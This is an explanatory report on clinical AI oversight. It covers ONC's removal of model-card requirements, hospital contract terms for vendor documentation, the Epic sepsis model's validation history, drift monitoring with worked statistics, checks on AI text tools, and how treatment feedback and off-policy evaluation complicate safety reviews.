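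The letter also mentions a 2024 settlement between Texas and a health care AI company over false claims about its products. California uses the case to argue that poor or misleading cards would explain why providers find them hard to use, and that ONC should improve the cards rather than abolish them. The case also shows that somebody still has to check what a developer writes on a card about its own product, although having the claims in writing makes them easier to check.

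In the final rule, ONC reasoned that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools in the health record fall outside FDA's device review. ONC had also told clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that the certification requirements would give them information to help them comply with the nondiscrimination rule. Removing the cards takes away that help, but hospitals must still comply.

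The second step of ONC's case therefore does not follow, because a card can protect patients even if no clinician reads it. It is still unknown whether the cards protected anyone in their first two years.

### Whether the savings justify the removal

HHS, ONC's parent department, estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes this as the present value of saving $108.1 million a year in perpetuity from 2027, at a 7% discount rate. The estimate covers all 14 removals and seven revisions in the rule, so the saving from model cards alone must be smaller unless another part of the rule adds costs.

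ONC predicted larger benefits in 2024, when it estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, or about $300 million a year. Even if model cards accounted for the entire $108.1 million, 36% of the predicted sepsis savings would cover their cost. ONC now says that the benefits have not appeared. Its estimate may well have been too optimistic, since ONC assumed that hospitals would read the attributes, understand them and switch to better models. But one year without published results is weak evidence against a ten-year forecast.

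Removing the duty also moves some of the work to hospitals. Suppose a developer spends 300 hours writing and maintaining the card for a model that 500 hospitals use. If each hospital instead spends ten hours requesting and chasing the same facts, the total is 5,000 hours. California similarly objected that ONC had ignored the burden on providers. If few hospitals ask, the total work falls, but hospitals know less about their tools.

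ONC has a stronger argument when it says that HTI-1 treated similar products differently. An electronic health record vendor had to document its sepsis model, while a competitor selling a standalone model did not. California responds that certified software is so common that its standards influence the whole industry. That may be true, but the competitor still has an advantage. ONC says it lacks the authority to impose one policy on all such products.

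Some of the burden had little to do with model cards. Developers complained that certified software had to support predictive tools using any item in a long federal list of data elements, including the type of a patient's phone number. ONC separately proposed shortening that list. ONC could also have cut costs by letting developers send the attributes straight to a hospital's AI committee, whose members were the most likely to use them, without building and maintaining screens for clinicians.

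### What a hospital can write into a contract

Hospitals should save the existing model cards before 28 December. Vendors may leave the screens in place after that date, since removing a working feature costs money and may annoy customers. ONC made this argument about the list of a patient's implanted devices, another function it proposed to drop. But a model card differs because its text goes out of date whenever the model changes. A screen that still shows results for version 2.1 after the vendor has installed version 3.0 could mislead a committee more than a blank screen.

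To obtain new information, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the training data, validation and monitoring plan in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. The 31 attributes are a convenient starting list, and the contract should reproduce them in full rather than cite the federal regulation, which will no longer contain them. The contract should also require facts that HTI-1 left out, such as performance at the hospital's own threshold.

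The following terms are examples for the sepsis alert, and a hospital's lawyers would need to adapt them.

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Before the tool goes live, the vendor will complete the attached list of 31 attributes. Where it has no information, it will say so and give the reason |
| Performance | The vendor will report sensitivity, positive predictive value and alerts per 1,000 admissions at the threshold the hospital plans to use, with the number of patients behind each figure |
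| Patient groups | The vendor will report the same results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and will name any group too small to assess |
| Updates | At least 30 days before it changes the model, its inputs or the default threshold, the vendor will send revised documentation with the changes marked |
| Faults | Within five working days of learning of a fault that could affect patients at any customer, the vendor will tell the hospital's named contact |
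| Local checks | The hospital may export every score, with its time and model version, and use the data to evaluate the tool |
| Sharing | The hospital may show the documentation to its staff, outside evaluators and regulators |
| Remedy | If the documentation is late or materially wrong, the hospital may switch the tool off and stop paying for it until the vendor corrects the problem |

The 30-day notice needs an exception for urgent safety fixes, with the vendor supplying the revised documentation afterward. None of the 31 attributes is the model's code or weights, though vendors may still object that the documentation would reveal trade secrets. If a vendor is worried about a particular detail, a confidentiality clause can keep it from competitors while letting the hospital's committee see it.

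A hospital has the most influence over getting documentation before it signs a contract, and some at renewal. If a predictive tool comes bundled with a record system the hospital already uses, the hospital can still refuse to switch the tool on until the documentation arrives.

Hospitals can also ask vendors for a voluntary model card. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) is free to copy, but its licence does not allow users to share altered versions, so a hospital can put extra questions about its own threshold on a separate sheet. Unlike a contract term, a voluntary card gives the hospital no remedy if the vendor stops updating it.

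### What a small hospital can realistically obtain

An independent hospital with a few dozen beds is unlikely to persuade a national record vendor to rewrite its standard contract. It can expect less resistance if it asks for documents that already exist. Certified developers had to prepare source attributes for the tools they supplied in 2025 and 2026, so sending a copy takes almost no effort. The hospital can also reasonably ask for the current version number, the notes that accompany each update and the name of someone to contact about faults.

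The buyer probably won't get a validation study on its own patients, or results for patient groups that the vendor never analysed. A small firm that wants its first customers may agree to more than a large health-record vendor would, though it may also have less test data to share.

If staff have time for only a few questions, they should ask which patients the developer tested the tool on and which uses the developer warns against. They should also ask for the tool's sensitivity and the share of its alerts that are correct at the default threshold, whether anyone has tested it at a hospital of similar size, and when the model last changed. The answers fit on one page, and a chief nurse or pharmacist can read them without training in statistics.

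Small hospitals can share the work. Those on the same record system could send one joint request through a user group or purchasing group. Some small hospitals get their record system through a larger neighbour, which may already have reviewed the same model and could share its findings. The small hospital would still need to check whether its patients and staffing are similar, since a review at a teaching hospital with a physician always on the ward may be of little use to a hospital where the physician is at home overnight.

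Even a short document gives the hospital a claim to test. Suppose the vendor reports a sensitivity of 80%, but at a small hospital the alert catches only 30 of 50 septic patients in a year. The observed sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. The vendor's figure lies outside that range, so the hospital has good reason to demand an explanation. If the vendor had claimed 70%, one year of data would not be enough to tell whether the claim was wrong.

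If a vendor will not answer, the hospital should record the item as "not tested" in its own statement of intended use. The hospital might accept several such entries for a tool that predicts missed appointments. For a sepsis alert, it should at least know which patients the developer tested the alert on and how many cases the alert missed, and it should leave the alert off if the vendor cannot say.

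## Periodic safety reviews and what they measure

A vendor's test results may not hold at a particular hospital, and a tool that works well at first can perform worse later. Hospitals therefore need to repeat their safety reviews for as long as they use a tool. The best-known example of the need for these reviews is a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before independent researchers published a test of it.

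### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, the health record vendor, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. University of Michigan researchers tested it on past records from their own hospital, covering about 38,500 adult hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalisations. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the alert threshold Michigan had adopted, the model identified 33% of the septic patients. It alerted on 18% of all hospitalisations, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

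Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to recognise sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores that came after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

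Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that physicians and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more septic patients, and the model already missed two-thirds of them at Michigan's threshold. Changing the threshold also wouldn't affect the AUC.

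Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also argued the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The Michigan team had cited the same 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, to show how little the model added. Staff would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find each one.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can refit to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the second version outperformed the first at every site. With the threshold set to find 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis,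 compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Wong and colleagues also excluded from the sensitivity calculation patients who became septic in the first hour of care, when Epic advises against relying on scores if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for about 42 of every 100 septic patients there (60% of the remaining 70).

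In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model. More than 100 organisations still used the weaker first version, three years after its replacement came out.

### Four kinds of change after launch

A tool that passes a local test can still get worse. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed a score that the Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million primary care patients to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. Performance did not change significantly between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, the positive predictive value among the top tenth of scores had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the score wrongly flagged an estimated 18,288 more patients.

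The model caught roughly 48% of the patients who went on to be admitted or die, both at the start and at the end. But that group had shrunk from 3.8% to 3.0% of all patients, so a rule that always flags the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk will produce more false positives. The lower rate would also explain why the drift remained when the researchers refitted the model without the inputs that had changed most.

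Drift is a change in patients, data or practice that makes a model perform differently than it did in testing. Software changes can have the same effect. Reviewers need to tell these causes apart because each requires a different repair.

A hospital's mix of patients changes when a pandemic arrives, a new cancer unit opens or the hospital merges with one in another town. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the use of a mortality prediction model on records from seven Toronto hospitals. Models transferred well from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not the other way around.

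The way a hospital records data can change even if its patients don't. If the laboratory starts to report lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, a result of 2 reaches the sepsis model as 18, which in the old units would normally mean the patient is close to death. Other changes turn out to be harmless. When two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift in the data.

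Changes in clinical practice can affect a model's performance because many models learn from what clinicians choose to measure. At another Toronto hospital, physicians began ordering two common blood tests less often, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Live use can also reveal a dependence on clinical practice that testing missed. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction of an early-warning model in a Swiss intensive care unit. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A low score could mean only that nobody had drawn blood recently. The model's developers had looked for this effect, but their test excluded periods when measurements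 were missing.

Software changes include new model versions, new default thresholds and broken connections to other systems. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6 for the first version of the Epic model and 14 for the second. A hospital that moved to the second version but kept the threshold at 6 would have had many more alerts than at 14.

### Reviewing the sepsis alert step by step

Suppose the hypothetical hospital reviews three months of data covering 2,500 admissions, 125 of them with sepsis. If the alert performs as documented, it flags 375 patients, 75 of whom have sepsis.

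Reviewers first compare the tool's live version, threshold and list of wards with the statement of intended use. They also ask a few nurses what they do when an alert appears and what they conclude when none does. If the version changed during the quarter, reviewers need separate results for each version.

Next, reviewers count the septic patients, which requires a fixed definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and scored the same predictions against three common definitions (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

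| Definition and usual purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

A hospital that switched definitions between reviews could see a large rise or fall in measured performance even though the tool had not changed. Treatment given after an alert can also distort the count, because it may prevent the outcome the model predicted.

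Once the count is settled, reviewers recompute the AUC, sensitivity and positive predictive value. To check calibration, they compare the sum of all 2,500 predicted risks with the 125 cases that occurred. Some products don't report a probability. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk, so reviewers of that model have to check how many patients in each score band had sepsis.

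Alert burden should include every alert staff receive, because one patient can trigger several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another evaluation of the second Epic model, found an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5% when it counted each hospital stay once. When it counted each prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Managers can use the per-stay figures to work out how many patients need assessment, but the per-prediction figures are closer to what nurses experience.

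The timing of alarms can suggest a simple fix. In the Swiss unit, 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of admission, when physicians were already at the bedside. The hospital stopped sending alarms to physicians during that hour.

Reviewers then read charts. A sample of false alerts may show a common cause, such as recent surgery. Missed cases are harder to sample. Of the 2,125 patients without an alert, only 50 had sepsis, so 40 charts picked at random would include about one missed case. Reviewers find these cases faster by starting with patients who had no alert but went to intensive care, died or had bacteria in their blood.

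A random sample is still useful because some definitions of sepsis leave out patients whom nobody treated. When Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3, they counted only patients who had received cultures and antibiotics. If both the model and the clinicians missed a patient's sepsis, the figures would omit that case. Suppose reviewers read 100 random charts from the 2,075 patients with neither an alert nor a sepsis label, and find no sepsis. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 60 patients, which is more than the 50 known misses.

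Incident reports and overrides can point to problems that the statistics don't show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also suggests monitoring IT tickets, near misses and the time staff spend dealing with the output. Incident reports are not enough by themselves, because staff report few problems with medical devices. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* makes this point about software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, and proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the images the software classifies as normal.

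A high override rate doesn't prove the alerts were wrong. Noori and colleagues also followed a tool in Vietnam that predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor. In one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Clinicians also ignored more alerts in the sickest patients, perhaps because they already knew those patients were deteriorating. Reviewers therefore need to check what happened to a sample of patients after an override.

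The review should end in a decision, and the committee in charge should record its reasons.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Results are within the expected range | Continue |
| The model ranks patients well, but there are too many false alerts or misses, or the risks are too high or low | Retune by changing the threshold or recalibrating the risks |
| Results are poor after surgery and adequate elsewhere | Restrict the alert to medical wards |
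| Vital signs no longer reach the model, or its output has led staff into serious error | Suspend until someone has found and fixed the cause |

If the hospital retunes or retrains the model, it must also update the statement of intended use.

### What one quarter of data can show

The 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured in *n* patients is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a sensitivity of 60% in 125 septic patients, the margin is 8.6 percentage points. Even if the alert has not changed, a quarterly result could easily fall between 51% and 69%.

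Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the alert finds 64 or fewer of 125 septic patients, a result just below that range. For a full year with 500 septic patients, the margin is 4.3 percentage points and the equivalent limit is 278 patients found. The table shows how often each rule would trigger an investigation.

| True sensitivity | One quarter, 125 patients | One year, 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
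| 60%, no change | 3% | 2% |
| 55% | 22% | 62% |
| 50% | 64% | Over 99% |

A single quarterly review would fail to detect a fall to 55% almost four times in five. Waiting for a year of data makes detection more likely, but by then the alert would have missed 25 more septic patients than expected.

Reviewers can detect smaller shortfalls by adding up results as they arrive. Suppose 125 patients have sepsis each quarter, and the alert finds 69, 68, 70 and 67 of them in four successive quarters. No single result is below the quarterly limit, but the total of 274 out of 500 is below the yearly limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does this continuously by adding each shortfall to a running total and raising an alarm when the total gets too large.

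These charts can raise false alarms too. Noori and colleagues used one to track a difference in accuracy between men and women, and the difference briefly crossed the chart's warning line. They attributed this to the small number of patients in each 18-day window.

### Setting thresholds for action in advance

Before seeing the data, the hospital should decide what result would lead to action. Otherwise, the review committee's opinion of the tool can lead it to explain away any bad quarter or treat a chance dip as proof of failure. The limits below are examples for the sepsis alert. The first three follow from the margins of error, and the hospital would choose the others from experience.

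| Measure | Expected in a quarter | Investigate if | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients found | 75 of 125 | 64 or fewer, or 278 or fewer of 500 over a year | Read the charts of all missed cases |
| Correct alerts | 75 of 375 (20%) | Below 16% | Look for a new patient group or a change in ordering |
| Patients with an alert | 375 of 2,500 | More than 410 | Check the version, threshold and list of wards |
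| Predicted cases divided by actual cases | 1.0 | Below 0.8 or above 1.25 | Check calibration by ward |
| Scores without a blood result from the past 24 hours | 10% | Above 15% | Check the laboratory connection and testing policy |

If each of the five measures has a 2.5% chance of crossing its limit by luck, about one quarterly review in eight will trigger an unnecessary investigation. Crossing a limit should therefore start an investigation, not automatically switch off the tool. A few events do justify immediate suspension, such as alerts appearing in the wrong patient's chart.

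Limits copied from a template can work badly. *SMART*, a documentation format for clinical AI, includes an example card that calls for a quarterly review and for revalidation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10%. If the 10% is relative, the hypothetical hospital would cross the limit whenever its quarterly count of septic patients differed from 125 by 13 or more, which would happen by chance about 25% of the time. If it means percentage points, sepsis would have to rise from 5% to above 15% of admissions to cross the limit.

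Statistical limits don't determine how much harm is acceptable. A large hospital system could detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 59%, which might not justify any change, while a small hospital could miss a fall from 60% to 45%. The committee should first decide how large a loss of performance would matter to patients, then work out how much data it needs to detect that loss.

### Calendar reviews, continuous monitoring and triggers

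A calendar review takes place on fixed dates whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so it can catch gradual changes that no single person would notice. But it is slow to catch sudden changes, so if a laboratory connection breaks in the first week of a quarter, the hospital might not find out for three months.

Continuous monitoring uses software to check for such failures every day. The sepsis alert flags about four patients a day. By chance, a day with no alerts would occur once or twice a quarter, but two in a row only about once in ten years. An automatic message to the IT department after two days without alerts would therefore cause few false alarms and catch a complete breakdown quickly.

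Software can also check for drift before patient outcomes are known. Subasri and colleagues compared the pattern of model outputs in a moving 14-day window with the pattern in earlier data. They found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but the moving window revealed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave. Updating the model when a shift appeared improved its performance during the pandemic. These were simulations on past records, so they don't show how a hospital would handle the warnings.

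*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes formal hypothesis tests for changes in the data and changes in model performance, which it treats as separate questions. Hospitals should also separate them, because a shift in patients' ages may do no harm, and a model can fail without any visible shift if the same inputs come to predict different outcomes. In a hospital with many patients, a difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter.

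Another method checks each output as it appears. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that uses a group of models to estimate the uncertainty of each result from a brain-bleed detector, so that a radiologist can examine doubtful scans more closely.

Event-triggered reviews start after events such as a serious incident, a new version or a change in testing policy. They focus effort where problems are most likely, but they depend on someone noticing the event and telling the reviewers. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* lists new treatment guidelines and new laboratory hardware among the causes of drift. The people who make those changes may not know that a model is affected. The hospital could add a question about affected models to the form the laboratory already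 fills in when it replaces a machine.

Studies of drift support combining regular reviews with extra ones after incidents. The veterans' score was stable for years before it changed, and Dutta and colleagues found no drift in their sepsis model when they tracked it every week for about six months. Frequent full reviews would have found no change for much of that time, but a hospital that reviewed only after incidents could have missed the veterans' score getting worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts or updates.

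A workable schedule for the sepsis alert would be daily automatic checks, a quarterly count of results and a full review with chart reading every six months. The first full review would fall on 1 March 2027, the date in the intended-use statement, unless one of the changes listed there triggers it earlier.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample did any monitoring after launch in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extensive framework in active use at Stanford Health Care. It covers whether a system runs properly, how well it performs and what effect it has, and is meant to lead to specific actions when the system fails. Hospitals without the resources to develop their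 own framework may be able to use shared tools. Vanderbilt researchers have released their monitoring platform as open-source software and are forming a group of health systems to use and improve it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*.

Nobody has yet shown which review schedule protects patients best. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found little direct evidence on monitoring in live use. The case for monitoring comes mainly from examples of models that got worse or never worked well.

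### Monitoring tools that write text

Reviewers can check a sepsis score against the patients' diagnoses, which they eventually learn, but an AI-written discharge summary has no single correct version, since two physicians could write different, equally good summaries. Reviewers therefore have to define what counts as an error in a summary, such as a missing drug, an invented diagnosis or a wrong dose.

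Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that ordinary drift monitoring suits these models poorly. A sepsis model gets worse as patients become less like those in its training data, but a general language model isn't trained on one hospital's patients. Its performance varies with the instructions it receives, the length of the record and how current its knowledge is. They therefore propose monitoring abilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use them.

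Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each tool omits information too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the errors, it finds that they occur when the patient's record exceeds a certain length, and it can shorten the input for all three tools. Pooling still needs testing as a method, and it can hide differences in harm, because an omission from patient instructions may be more dangerous than the same omission from a draft that a physician will correct. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need separate monitoring and human oversight.

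*IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco chose what to measure for AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits. A panel of clinicians, data scientists and others rated possible measures from 1 to 9. A measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility, which excluded measures that seemed valuable but could not be collected.

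Since people cannot read every output, some hospitals may use a second language model as a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that researchers have used such judges to assess clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and summaries of radiology reports. Kellogg and colleagues suggest having the judge screen outputs and people review the ones it flags, but warn that the judge needs validation too.

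Suppose 40 of 1,000 discharge summaries contain a serious error. A judge that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries would send human reviewers 80 summaries instead of all 1,000, and 32 of those 80 would contain real errors. Eight errors would remain among the 920 summaries the judge did not flag, and reviewers who read 100 of those at random would have about a 40% chance of finding none. To measure how many errors the judge misses, the hospital could have physicians plant known errors in a set of test summaries and count how many it catches.

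Another inexpensive check is to ask the model the same question several times. At the University of California San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged the answers of a language model that used patients' charts to answer questions for a sepsis quality report. Its repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 100% on whether a patient was pregnant and 86.4% on whether an infection was present, which takes more interpretation. Reviewers can use disagreement to identify questions that need a person, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

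Kellogg and colleagues point out that hospitals may not always know when a vendor has changed the underlying model. A hospital can keep a fixed set of perhaps 200 old charts, each with a physician's list of facts that the summary must include, and run the tool on them every week. Because the charts stay the same, a drop from 97% of those facts one week to 91% the next probably means that something in the software has changed. The hospital should replace some of the charts from time to time so that the set still resembles its current patients, and score both the old and new sets each time.

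## Reviewing a tool whose advice changes the outcome

When staff respond to a sepsis alert by treating an infection early, some patients never develop the organ failure that defines sepsis. Those alerts then appear as false alarms in the hospital's data. A safety review that compares alerts with recorded outcomes can therefore count a tool's successes as errors, and a hospital that relies on the review may switch off a tool that works.

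### How treatment changes the sepsis alert's results

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's alert had 60% sensitivity and 20% positive predictive value in a silent test, when nobody on the wards saw the alerts. A year later, with the alert live, the hospital admits the same mix of 10,000 patients, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 100 of the 300 patients the alert correctly flags.

| | Silent test | Live alert |
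|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 500 | 400 |
| Cases with an alert | 300 | 200 |
| Cases without an alert | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% (300 of 1,500) | 13% (200 of 1,500) |
| Predicted cases divided by actual cases | 1.0 | 1.25 |

The alert prevented sepsis in 100 patients, but every measure of its performance got worse. Its positive predictive value is now below the 16% minimum the hospital set for its quarterly reviews, so reviewers would check whether the patient population or test ordering had changed.

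An alert that helped nobody could produce the same results. If treatment made no difference, but 100 fewer patients arrived with the kinds of infection the model detects best, the hospital would again record 400 cases, 200 of them with an alert. Reading the charts of false alerts helps a little. A patient with bacteria in the blood who received antibiotics an hour after the alert and stayed well may have benefited from it, though nobody can be sure that patient would otherwise have developed sepsis.

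Treatment can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. Some definitions of sepsis count only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If alerts prevent no sepsis but lead physicians to order both for 100 patients whose organ failure has another cause, the hospital would record 600 cases, 400 of them with an alert. Sensitivity would rise to 67% and positive predictive value to 27%.

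A tool can do harm while its measured accuracy holds steady or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better. They then die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC goes up. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk if a hospital withholds a form of artificial lung support from patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If the technology later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would not find out, because it would no longer offer them the treatment.

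van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. Their proof covers a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Even so, it shows a problem with the hospital's quarterly limits, which treat a ratio of 1.0 between predicted and actual cases as the expected result. If the live alert prevents sepsis, the ratio should rise.

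### How retraining can remove a useful alert

A hospital that sees a model's performance fall may retrain it on recent data. Suppose the 1,500 patients with alerts include 1,000 at moderate risk and 500 at high risk, and early treatment prevents a third of the cases in each group.

| Group | Patients | Sepsis if staff see no alert | Sepsis if staff act on the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 80 (8%) |
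| High risk | 500 | 180 (36%) | 120 (24%) |

A model retrained on data from the year the tool was live estimates an 8% risk for moderate-risk patients, which is below the 10% alert threshold, so it stops flagging them. They no longer get early treatment, and 40 more of them develop sepsis each year. Positive predictive value nevertheless rises from 13% to 24%, because the remaining alerts are all for high-risk patients. If the hospital retrains again on the new data, the estimated risk for the moderate-risk group returns to 12% and the alerts resume.

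Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated retraining can produce this kind of oscillation. Retraining can also settle on a risk estimate that is a poor guide to who needs treatment, because it already includes the effect of acting on the score. They showed that performance can get worse even if each new version uses a better fitting method.

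One remedy is to model the effect of treatment explicitly, but that requires recording how staff responded to each score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that this is often impractical, particularly in the UK, and that updating the model safely requires recent data from patients treated without the score. Liley and colleagues also suggest keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom clinicians don't see the score.

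### Estimating the effect of treatments nobody gave

Reviewing a tool that recommends treatment is harder. If the tool recommended a high dose of a drug and the physician gave a low one, the chart shows only what happened after the low dose. Comparing this patient with others who received the high dose can mislead, because physicians tend to give higher doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die whatever the dose.

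Statistical adjustment can correct for differences between patients only if the hospital recorded them. If a physician held back fluids because a patient looked breathless, and nobody wrote that down, no adjustment can account for it. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* therefore advises readers to ask whether a model had access to everything that influenced the clinicians' decisions.

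Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from past records how patients would have done under a new treatment policy. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for a patient in a given condition. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose actual care resembled what the new policy would have recommended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the estimate, shown here in simpler notation:

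*V* = (1/*N*) × Σ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ

*w*ₙ = ∏ [*e*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *b*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

- *V* is the estimated average outcome under the new policy, and *N* is the number of patients.
- *R*ₙ is the outcome for patient *n*, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death.
- *s*ₜ is the patient's recorded condition at decision *t*, and *a*ₜ is the treatment the clinicians gave.
- *e*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and *b*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that clinicians would.
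- *w*ₙ is the patient's weight. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the ratios for all of a patient's decisions, and Σ means adding up the results for all patients.

Suppose clinicians made two treatment decisions for a patient, and both times gave the treatment the tool recommends. If clinicians choose that treatment for half of similar patients at the first decision and 80% at the second, the patient's weight is (1/0.5) × (1/0.8), or 2.5. The weight is above 1 because the patient also represents others in the same condition who received different treatment. If the tool recommends only one treatment at each decision and the clinicians gave a different one even once, the weight is zero.

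The share of usable patient histories falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If clinicians match the recommendation 70% of the time, independently at each of ten decisions, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, of histories match at every decision. From 500 septic patients, the hospital would have 14 usable histories, each with a weight of about 35. If mortality among those 14 patients were 20%, the margin of error would be roughly 21 percentage points. With 20 decisions, fewer than one history in a thousand would match.

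Researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. They can check how much information remains by calculating the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If one patient has a weight of 100 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that one patient.

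Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods on intensive care patients with sepsis. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had histories that matched the learned policy. These patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. A policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs appeared to do best under one of the estimators, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither.

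### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records used reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions with the best eventual outcome. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that, every four hours, recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The model classified each patient's condition as one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses.

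The researchers developed the model on one database and tested it on 79,073 admissions in another. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the model's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' care. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to those the model recommended.

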